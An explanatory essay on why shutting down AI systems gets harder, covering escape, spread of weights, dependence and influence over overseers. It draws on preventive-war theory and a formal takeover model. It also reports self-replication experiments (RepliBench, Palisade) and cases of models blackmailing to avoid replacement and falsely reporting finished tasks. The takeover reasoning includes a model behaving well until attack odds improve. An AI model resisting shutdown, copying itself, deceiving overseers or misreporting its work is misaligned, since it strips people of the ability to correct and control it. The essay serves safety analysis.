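# When Shutting Down an AI System Stops Being Cheap

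## What it means to stop an AI system, and where the cost comes from

An AI system is software, so people can stop it by taking away the computers it runs on. When a model runs only on its developer's machines, an engineer can cut off its users or halt its processes within minutes, and can undo either step if the alarm turns out to be false. A *kill switch* is any means, prepared in advance, of stopping a system quickly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants already use them widely, and describes versions for each layer of the hardware and software beneath an AI system.

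The ease of all this depends on where the model is, who relies on it and who gives the order, and each of these can change. Two quantities matter for any proposed shutdown: the chance that it works, and what people lose or damage by carrying it out. The second is the *cost of stopping*. The *preventive window* is the period in which the chance is still high and the cost still one that people would accept. (Deciding when to use the window resembles an old problem in the study of war, whether a state should fight a rising rival now or face it later.)

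### What a running model is

A large language model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that training produces. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses Kimi K2.6 as its worked example. Anyone may download this model's trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on a portable drive.

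To produce text, a server loads the weights into its chips' memory and reads through them again for every new fragment of a word. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips can do this for many people at once. Epoch AI calculates that the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users share it. Each user has a separate *instance* of the model, and all the instances on the rack use the same weights. A large developer keeps copies of the weights on many racks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI used this capacity both for research and to serve around a billion people. So "the model" that someone proposes to switch off is many copies of one file, with an enormous number of separate conversations running on them.

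Training a model takes far more hardware than running one. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the computing, while running it takes only a few. People who want to stop a training run can look for large, conspicuous buildings, but a finished copy is much harder to find because it needs so few chips.

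On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software gives it a goal, treats its output as instructions, carries them out and feeds back the results. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides this work among three computers. An inference server holds the model's weights and generates the text. A scaffold server runs the loop. It keeps the record of the task so far, sends it to the inference server and determines how to handle the reply. An execution server runs whatever code the model has written.

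The phrase "the machine the agent runs on" is ambiguous in a way that matters for stopping an agent, because the agent's code and its model's weights can be on different computers. An agent may be editing files on somebody's laptop while its weights sit in Anthropic's data centre, where it has no better access to them than an outside hacker. Closing the laptop stops only that agent, while blocking an account at the inference server stops every agent that depends on the account, wherever its code runs. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, had this second kind of stop in mind in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) when he said that whoever deployed an agent can interrupt it by denying it computing power.

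### Four things that "stopping" can mean

The smallest kind of stop ends a single task. An operator kills a process or revokes a password, and loses the unfinished work. This doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

When a company withdraws a model from customers, its servers stop answering requests for the model, but the model's file stays where it was. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, from all users after a US government order, and it had restored access by July 1 (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Ordinary retirement is reversible for the same reason. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so that it could bring any of them back. Claude Opus 3, retired on January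 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement still has drawbacks, since some users value a particular model even when a better one exists, and researchers lose something to study.

Developers can also resume a halted training run from its latest *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the weights saved periodically during the run. The developer still pays for the idle chips, and training finishes later. For a company racing its competitors, the delay may well be worse than the expense.

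If a developer deletes every copy of an AI system, it loses everything the training produced. Nobody can show that every copy is gone, either. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints, and a developer with access to the hardware could have extracted another.

Ending a task, withdrawing a model and pausing a training run cause little disruption mainly because the developer can undo them. An overseer who can restart a system tomorrow can reasonably stop it today on fairly weak evidence, since a false alarm means losing a day of service. But this holds only while the developer has the sole copy. Once someone else has the weights, they can keep supplying the model after the developer withdraws it, and keep training their copy after the developer pauses.

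### Leike's rule of thumb

Jan Leike turned this condition into a test in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), written while Leike worked at OpenAI. Leike's definition is that you control a model if you can shut it down, limit who can use it, move it to another machine or erase it. Leike suggested that, for the near future, a good way to tell is whether the model is running on your servers. If it is and it does harm, you can't undo the harm, but you can stop the model once you notice, which limits any further harm.

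Legally owning a model is of little help if it is running on somebody else's server, because the people who run the server may refuse a request to stop it or not answer at all. Leike also thought an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are very easy to make, while recovering the model means finding and securing every one.

The phrase "your servers" can mislead, because cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer therefore controls the machines more through contracts and passwords than through possession. The cloud company could also shut the system down.

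Leike did not think that every escape would end in catastrophe. He thought an escaped model would most likely fall behind, because training a better one takes many chips and rare skill. It might only earn enough to pay its cloud bills, perhaps through crime. How reassuring this is depends on how hard it is for an escaped model to find hardware and keep up, and that difficulty has been changing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) acknowledges that a leading model would still have to get its weights out or recreate them, then find substantial hardware. But it adds that small open-weight models are improving quickly and that a capable system might be able to use a cheaper substitute for itself.

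### What "just switch it off" assumes

The common reply to worries about dangerous AI is that computers have off switches. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how safeguards could fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that this reply is correct in many settings. They note, however, that it assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time and trace it to parts of the system within their reach, and that the interruption will not create a greater hazard than the one it removes.

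A single company running a chatbot can often meet all of these conditions, but each can fail even when the switch works. Testing may miss behaviour that appears only in real use, and people cannot review everything a fast system does. On reach, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If several instances pass their results to one another and to other automated systems, switching off one may leave the rest running. The greater hazard is that an organisation may keep both the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable way of doing without it.

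Four developments can undermine these assumptions, and so bring the cheap shutdown to an end.

*Escape* breaks the assumption about reach. In *self-exfiltration*, a model copies its own weights to computers outside its developer's control, so the developer can shut down only the original. If the model then sets up running copies and keeps them supplied with money and computing power, without human help, that is *autonomous replication*. A related case, *rogue deployment*, is a model running without its developer's knowledge or permission. This can happen inside the developer's own data centre, where the developer can reach the hardware but hasn't noticed the model.

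*Spread of copies* also breaks the assumption about reach, but here people copy the model. A thief takes the weights, or a developer publishes them, creating an *open-weight model*. Leike counted open models as exfiltrated from the moment of release. Copies can spread in these ways even if the model never misbehaves, and the developer may have intended them to.

With *dependence*, operators can still see the system and switch it off, but they can no longer assume that stopping it will do no more harm than letting it run. If hospitals, banks or power companies have built their work around a system and have no substitute ready, removing it causes damage of its own. Dependence is the easiest of the four to reduce in advance, at least in theory. Sienicki and Sienicki point to independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions.

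*Influence over overseers* fits the list of assumptions less neatly. If the system can persuade the people watching it that nothing is wrong, it breaks the assumption about noticing in time. But it can also influence the decision whether to intervene, which the list doesn't cover. Elsewhere, Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect, understand, decide and intervene. A system could sway what its overseers decide even if they can still detect a problem and intervene.

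People can fail at that step even when no AI is involved. In February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator, and none pressed the marked stop button beside it. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that a switch is only equipment, and that institutions have to organise stopping by deciding who may act, on what evidence, and who is accountable if nobody does.

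The four causes affect shutdown in different ways. Escape and spread mostly lower the chance that a shutdown succeeds, but they also raise its cost because the remaining measures interfere more with other people's machines. Dependence raises the cost without changing the chance of success. Influence may change neither, because it affects whether anyone attempts a shutdown. The causes probably also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Barnett, who examines whether governments could still restrain AI development as a whole, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. That last rating concerns lobbying and propaganda by companies, and may be too optimistic for a system that had itself won over the people in charge.

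### Sourbut's six properties

*Can't we just unplug it?* (Oliver Sourbut, 2023) writes up an answer to British foreign ministry officials who had asked whether one could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. It names six properties that make any system hard to unplug, with examples drawn from pandemics, banks and ant colonies as much as from computers.

| Property | Meaning | Nearest of the four causes | Assumption it breaks |
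|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | None | Noticed in time |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power or its harmful ends | Influence, in part | Noticed in time |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Spread of copies | Parts within reach |
| Dependence | Its removal damages other things that people value | Dependence | No greater harm |
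| Defence | It can act against those who try to stop it | Influence, in part | No greater harm, and the decision to act |
| Expansionism | It replicates, propagates or grows | Escape and spread of copies | Parts within reach |

The two lists overlap a good deal, but rapidity has no counterpart among the four causes because it concerns speed. A system that gains power quickly enough can close the preventive window while it is still on its developer's servers and nobody depends on it. Defence is broader than influence over overseers. Sourbut includes propaganda and legal protection, but also weapons and cyberattacks, which would make trying to stop a system dangerous in itself. Ordinary good engineering adds to robustness, which makes a system harder to shut down. Software engineers deliberately duplicate components so that a service survives the loss of a machine or its power supply.

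According to Sourbut, enough of any one of the six can make a system very hard to unplug. Sourbut especially emphasizes expansionism because it so often brings the others with it. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, with emotional attachment to AI companions perhaps mattering as much as economic need. Sourbut acknowledges that the post mostly leaves open who would do the unplugging and how they would come to agree.

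### Whether a system can be stopped, and whether it resists

Discussions of AI shutdown often begin with the system's motives, which Sourbut treats as separate from the mechanics of unplugging it. A system pursuing an ongoing task will usually do better at it if nobody switches it off, which may give it an incentive to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* provides some experimental support for this worry. Researchers placed 16 models in fictional companies, and in at least some cases models from every developer resorted to acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

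An AI system can be impossible to recall even if it never resists shutdown, as when copies of an open-weight model are on thousands of private drives. A model that resists every shutdown attempt is still easy to stop if its weights are only on one company's servers and the staff there have the passwords and are willing to use them. Commercial pressure can also make a system harder to stop, whether or not the system resists. Sourbut observes that developers competing for customers have their own reasons to build systems that are robust, that gain power quickly and that people come to depend on.

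Leike argues that a developer can be wrong about a model's aims and still stop it, as long as the model can't escape. A model that gains the ability to escape won't necessarily choose to, but safety then depends on it not seriously trying, and the developer has to show that it won't.

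## Theory: when it pays to stop a system early

A state wages a *preventive war* when it fights a rising rival now, while it would probably win, rather than accept a weaker position later. Political scientists have worked out exact conditions under which fighting early is the better choice, so we can check how much of the theory still holds when the rival is an AI system.

### Why a weakening side may fight now

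War destroys things that both sides value, so if two states can foresee how a war would end, both do better by agreeing to something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight anyway. One reason is that states hide or exaggerate their strength. Another, which explains preventive war, is that a bargain may suit both sides but one of them cannot commit to keeping it.

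In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both states value the next period's prize at a fraction δ of the current one. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period, then rises to p₂ and stays there. Fighting a war reduces B's payoff by c_B.

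Once A has grown stronger, it will demand as much as it can without provoking B to fight. A can't credibly promise otherwise, because no authority stands above states to enforce the promise. The most it can do is hand B the entire prize in the first period. Even that isn't enough, and B attacks at once, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream of prizes worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30% to 60%, and B would lose 2 by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 10, minus 2, which is 5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 now and a fifth of the prize in each later period, worth 2.8 altogether, so it attacks. A permanent even split would also give B 5, and would give A 5 instead of the 3 or less it can expect from war, but A can't commit to that split.

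The two states agree about who is stronger, fully understand each other's aims, and are not unusually aggressive. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by A. B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting in the second period rather than giving in, A would gain no leverage by growing stronger, and B would have no reason to attack early.

Fearon doesn't think this logic often causes wars on its own. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon thinks this fear mainly made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

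Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put the argument in a more general form. Let M₁(t) be what side 1 can secure for itself by force at time t, M₂(t) the same for side 2, and B the total value of what they are dividing. If side 1 is the one gaining strength, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the shift in power over a single period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. For very patient states, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the jump in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining side attacks only to prevent a jump of more than 25 percentage points. Because the condition compares one period with the next, a slow rise to the same final strength may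 never trigger a war.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that doing so year after year costs more than removing the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to Secretary of State Dulles about the cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union indefinitely. The equivalent for AI would be a company that can closely monitor a suspect model but has to pay for the monitoring as long as the model runs.

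### Humanity as the declining side

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. Humanity is then in state B's position. It could offer these systems a bargain, but their power will probably keep growing, and humanity has no reason to expect them to keep to today's terms.

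Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the shift to be large. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and developers have strong financial reasons to supply both. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems also help to build better AI systems, which could make progress accelerate. Steady improvement alone might still allow bargaining. By Powell's condition, the dangerous cases are sudden new abilities and accelerating progress, since both could cause a great deal of change in one period. This fits Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast capabilities grow and to restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

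An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over. Fearon observed that states struggle to reach deals about strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, because whoever gets the territory will have more bargaining power in the next negotiation. Goldstein argues that off-switches pose the same problem, because agreeing to one weakens the system and leaves it less able to hold people to their side of the deal.

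### Where the comparison with war fails

Goldstein's argument covers only systems of roughly human power, because much weaker ones pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. It therefore leaves out the early phase, when a model runs only on its developer's servers and little is lost by stopping it.

Stopping an AI model in that phase is very different from going to war, partly because the developer loses so little by doing it. The developer also doesn't need the AI's agreement, so there is no bargain that could break down. And the developer can restart the AI later, whereas in Fearon's model of war the winner settles the dispute permanently.

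These differences make early action much easier to justify than it is in the theory of war. When d is close to zero, almost any expected rise in the other side's power satisfies Powell's condition. The differences also make a single stop less decisive. A state that wins a preventive war has dealt with its rival, but pausing a model only delays the problem, and the developer will face the same decision when it wants to restart.

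Stopping is one-sided only between a developer and its own model, so the original theory applies between countries with little change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state which reached superintelligence first might become so strong that nobody could hold it to earlier promises, which would give its rivals reason to attack beforehand. A government that halts its own developers may worry that a rival will reach superintelligence first.

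As escape or dependence makes a system harder to stop, the comparison with war becomes closer. The overseers, who are the declining side, then have a commitment problem of their own too. They often plan to let a system run and switch it off if it misbehaves. That is easy to promise when a stop means losing a day of service, but the plan relies on their future selves being willing to accept whatever losses a stop would cause by then. If everyone can see that the overseers would back down once those losses had grown, the overseers have a reason to act now, just as state B does.

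### How much evidence a stop needs

A simple calculation shows how quickly the case for stopping can weaken. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, s the chance that an attempt to stop it works, L the loss that a successful stop would avert, and C the cost of stopping. Overseers pay C whether or not the system was dangerous, and benefit only if it was dangerous and the stop works. So stopping pays when

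p × s × L > C

which means that the evidence has to push p above a threshold

p* = C/(sL)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The loss L is 1,000 throughout, so a cost of 10 is 1% of the loss. The last column is for the case where overseers perceive only a fifth of the true danger, perhaps because the system has influenced them.

| Situation | C | s | Threshold p* | True danger needed if overseers see a fifth of it |
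|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only on its developer's servers | 10 | 0.99 | about 1% | about 5% |
| People depend on it | 60 | 0.99 | about 6% | about 30% |
| Copies have spread | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| People depend on it and copies have spread | 60 | 0.1 | 60% | never reached |

In the first row, overseers can act on a suspicion that is wrong 98 times in 100. In the last row, they must think the system is more likely dangerous than not before they stop it. Dependence raises the threshold about sixfold, and spread raises it about tenfold. Because the threshold is one quantity divided by the other, the two effects multiply to about sixtyfold. If overseers also see only a fifth of the danger, even a system certain to be dangerous looks only 20% likely to be so. That is well below the 60% threshold, so they never order the stop.

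The threshold can also exceed 100%. If s is 0.1 and L is 1,000, a stop that costs more than 100 isn't worth attempting even if everyone knows the system is dangerous, so people would have to find some way to live with the system.

In the formula, s should be the chance of stopping a system *if it is dangerous*. A company might rehearse shutdowns on a well-behaved model, succeed 99 times in 100, and still face much worse odds against a model that had prepared for the attempt. Overseers may not notice the difference. Goldstein expects people to overrate their chances in a conflict with AI because many doubt that AI systems could ever be agents. Overseers who wrongly expect s to stay high will see little harm in delaying a shutdown.

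The formula also leaves out the possibility that a failed stop provokes something worse, which would raise the threshold further. C = 60 is only a guess at the effect of dependence, and a proper estimate has to come from cases where people lost a model they were using.

### The case for waiting

A threshold of 1% does not justify stopping almost every system, partly because the low cost in the first row is for a temporary stop. Giving up a useful system for good would mean losing all its future benefits, and that loss may be large from the first day.

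The other argument for waiting is that evidence improves. Suppose overseers put the danger at 5% while the model is still only on its developer's servers. Stopping it now carries an expected loss of 10.5, made up of 10 from the shutdown itself and 0.5 from the small chance that the model is dangerous and the stop fails. Suppose also that a month-long test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If overseers wait for the result, they will have to stop the model only one time in twenty, and their expected loss falls to about 1.

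That assumes the system will be as easy to stop at the end of the month as it is now. If copies spread and dependence grows during that time, as in the last row of the table, the expected loss from waiting is 48. Waiting and stopping now have equal expected losses when the chance of this is about 20%. Anyone deciding whether to wait therefore needs to forecast when the system will become harder to stop, as well as estimate how dangerous it is.

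The calculation also favors waiting by assuming that a dangerous model does no harm during the month and that the test is never wrong. If the test caught fewer than about four in five dangerous models, a clean result would still leave the chance of danger above 1%. Overseers would then have reason to stop the model whatever the result, so waiting for the test would be pointless.

Often the best choice is to pause the model while testing it, and restart it if the result is good. States at war have no such option. Users lose a month of service, but during the pause the model can't escape and people can't grow more dependent on it, so the chance to stop it isn't lost. But this works only for evidence people can gather without using the system, and with new technologies much of the evidence comes from use.

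### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The best-known statement of it, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge goes on to say that by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

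Marvin Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or what cars would do to the air. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political obstacle: groups form with an interest in keeping the technology, and they resist control. In the formula, dependence raises C and also creates groups that will argue that p is low.

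The dilemma does not mean that control always fails, though it is sometimes read that way. As a technology matures, the evidence about its danger improves and the threshold for acting on that evidence rises. Control fails if the threshold stays above the estimated probability of danger. Suppose that overseers estimate this probability at 0.5% when the threshold is 1%, and at 30% when the threshold has reached 60%. Their estimate has risen sixtyfold, but they did not have enough reason to stop at either point.

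Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects in its early years, so he concentrated on how to keep it controllable. He argued that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. He called such decisions *corrigible*, a word AI safety researchers now use for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) list more of his advice that later writers have mostly neglected, such as keeping several technical options available and limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes.

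Croy objects that staying correctable costs money, often a lot. Deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. If prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, nobody could say whether the expense was worthwhile. Croy argues that prediction improves gradually. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee the effects of the car.

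Croy seems right about this, and it makes the dilemma less severe for AI. A developer releasing its tenth model can learn from the nine earlier ones, and a rough estimate is enough when the threshold is 1%. The exception is the case that worried Goldstein, where an ability appears suddenly, because experience with earlier models is then least useful for predicting what the new one will do.

### Why a system might move first

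So far this section has considered only people's decisions. A system that expects people to stop it, and has goals that stopping it would frustrate, may have its own reason to act early. Goldstein notes that a rising power can foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can cause war in much the same way as a shift in power, because a side that holds back gives that advantage to its rival. Suppose a state's chance of winning is f higher than usual if it attacks first, and f lower if its rival does. No peaceful division of the prize is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an f of just over 12.5 percentage points is enough. The advantage could be far larger between a developer and a model able to escape. The developer almost always wins if it acts while it holds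 the only copy of the weights, but it may never fully win if the model copies itself elsewhere first.

In Fearon's model, the rising side can avoid war by giving up some of its new strength, so that its rival no longer wants to attack. An AI system could do something similar by accepting limits and close monitoring. But the rival has to be able to rely on the concession, and it is very hard to check an AI system's claim that it has not made a hidden copy of itself.

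Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives the most explicit treatment of the system's choice. It considers a system that earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and values each later step at a fraction γ of the one before. At each step there is a fixed chance h that people will shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. The system can instead seize control, which always succeeds and prevents any later shutdown. To do so, it gives up one step's reward and a further one-off amount K. Saklakov writes p and C for h and K, but those letters already have other meanings here.

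A system that never resists can expect a total reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). One that takes over at once can expect γ/(1 − γ) − K. Takeover therefore pays when

K < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 steps of reward and a free takeover is worth 99, so the system would give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to be safe from shutdown. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, it would give up at most 3.74. A very short-sighted system, with γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown per step, wouldn't take over even for free.

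Saklakov concludes from this that a patient system whose values don't forbid takeover will usually want to take over, and that people who understand this will try to shut it down first. If the system loses nothing by fighting, there is no stable peace. A system that cares enough about human wishes never fights, but this is true by definition, because Saklakov represents such a system by making K very large.

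The algebra is correct, but how well it applies to real systems depends heavily on Saklakov's assumptions, starting with the one that takeover always succeeds. The possibility of failure is simple to add to the model. Suppose that an attempt works with probability q, and that people shut the system down for good if it fails. In the first example, an attempt is then worthwhile for the system only if q is above 51%, even if trying has no other downside. That threshold rises to 92% if the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step and falls to 9% if it is 10%, because a system that expects to be shut down soon has less to lose by trying. Overseers who shut systems down more readily thus give a badly motivated one more reason to resist, unless they also keep its chance of success very low. If that chance is below about 1%, an attempt isn't worthwhile in this example even if shutdown is certain at the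 next step.

The result also depends on shutdown being permanent. If people instead paused the system for one step and then restarted it, the system would lose almost nothing from a 1% chance of a pause, and the gain from takeover in the first example would disappear. So a reversible stop gives the system less reason to resist, and overseers lose less by using it. But people can't credibly promise to restart a system if they discover that its aims are bad. A system with bad aims would account for this, so Fearon's commitment problem returns, with people as the side that can't commit.

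Saklakov's claim that conflict becomes inevitable depends on a table of payoffs, most of them described only in words. If people try to shut the system down, it gets zero if it doesn't resist and "Low", with no number, if it does. When "Low" is above zero, both sides fight, as Saklakov says. When it is below zero, a system facing shutdown does better by giving in, and each side's best choice depends on what the other does. People would rather trust a system that is going to cooperate, but a system they trust would rather attack. Peace is therefore still unstable, but open conflict is no longer the only possible result.

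The argument also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Yet Saklakov argues in the same paper that working out an advanced system's incentives may be computationally intractable. Overseers would in practice act on an uncertain estimate of danger, as in the formula for p*, and might well leave a dangerous system running or stop a harmless one.

Finally, the cost of takeover and its chance of success never change in Saklakov's model, so a system that wants to take over gains nothing by waiting. Growing capabilities, which Saklakov acknowledges would complicate this, can make waiting the better choice. If the free attempt in the first example had a 55% chance of success now and a 90% chance twenty steps later, attacking now would be worth about 54. Cooperating for twenty steps and then attacking would be worth about 76, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. Such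 a system would behave well for as long as its chances were improving fast enough, and during that time overseers could learn very little about its aims from its good behaviour.

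## Experiments on whether a model can copy itself to other machines

A system that expects to be shut down gains by acting before the shutdown only if it has a fair chance of success. For a model on its developer's servers, success would mean getting a working copy onto somebody else's hardware. To do this, the model has to obtain its weights, move them, find hardware that can run them, start a copy there and keep that copy running. Experiments have covered each of these steps, but no main experiment has covered all five.

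The first step is trivial for an agent running on an open-weight model, but an agent running on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, would have to break into its developer's servers.

### Early tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked two open-weight models to set up a separate running copy of themselves on a computer they could already use. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. In a larger 2025 study by the same group, 11 of 32 systems could do it. The weights were already available, there were no security measures to get past, and nobody tried to remove the copy, so the trials mostly tested whether a model could install software from a command line.

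The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a broader study in April 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divided autonomous replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy, and staying on the new machine for a long time, and tested these abilities separately with 20 families of tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the families, and on the hardest tasks in 9. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts can meet it. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security. They failed every attempt at an identity check of the kind a financial company might require, for which they had to produce a selfie and a matching fake ID.

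AISI claimed only that a model probably has to be able to do every part of the benchmark to replicate itself, and that it might still fail at the whole process even if it can do each part. A model that completed each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five in sequence only about a third of the time, because the probabilities multiply. The scores may understate what the models could do, since some models reported finishing tasks they had never attempted and others refused to continue once they identified the environment as simulated.

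Models improved quickly at the individual tasks involved in self-replication. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing, and they were weakest at the later steps.

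### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a security lab in the United States, combined several of the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent had to break into the machine that would hold the copy. Most runs used two simulated computers on an isolated network. The agent worked from one, which also stored a set of weights, and the other was a server with suitable GPUs and a single planted security flaw. The researchers gave the agent one prompt, telling it to get into the server and install everything a copy would need: the weights, the software that runs them, and the *harness*, the program that lets a model act as an agent. It then worked without help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a test request.

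The Qwen models installed their own weights. According to Min in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, the files for Claude and GPT are not publicly available, so Palisade had those models install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, which take up about 119 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
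| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

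The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 falls only to about 72%, but GPT-5.4 falls to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for a test of ability, particularly since Palisade could often get past a refusal by rewording the request. The samples are also small. With 36 runs, GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 50%, so its tie with Qwen3.6-27B is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable. The gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

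Most of that gap between the two models came from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, and produced a working copy in 29. So the newer model was mainly better at moving a very large file and getting difficult software to run. Developers want their models to be good at this kind of work, so they are unlikely to limit it for safety reasons.

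The test left out several real-world obstacles, which matter as much as the scores. The weights were already on the agent's machine, so no model had to steal a guarded file. Palisade named the target in the prompt and equipped it with GPUs. The target had no firewall or intrusion detection, and it stored its login details where real web applications rarely do. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs.

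In some successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. This suggests an easier way for an agent running on a closed model to escape. It could take its instructions and notes and continue on a public model's weights. It isn't obvious that this would be the same system, since it would keep aims that came from the prompt but lose those that came from the closed model's training.

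### Chains of copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. Each stage started from a saved success of the previous one. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the whole chain with a single attempt at each stage, but a copy that can keep trying would have a higher chance.

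In a separate demonstration on ordinary rented machines, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, leaving a working copy at each stop. It started from one prompt, and Palisade had set up each machine so that the next target was easy to find. A court order in one country would leave the copies in the others running, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's remark that shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

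Palisade then built a public simulator that combines the measured times and success rates with an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade presents this as an upper limit, not a forecast, according to The Decoder.

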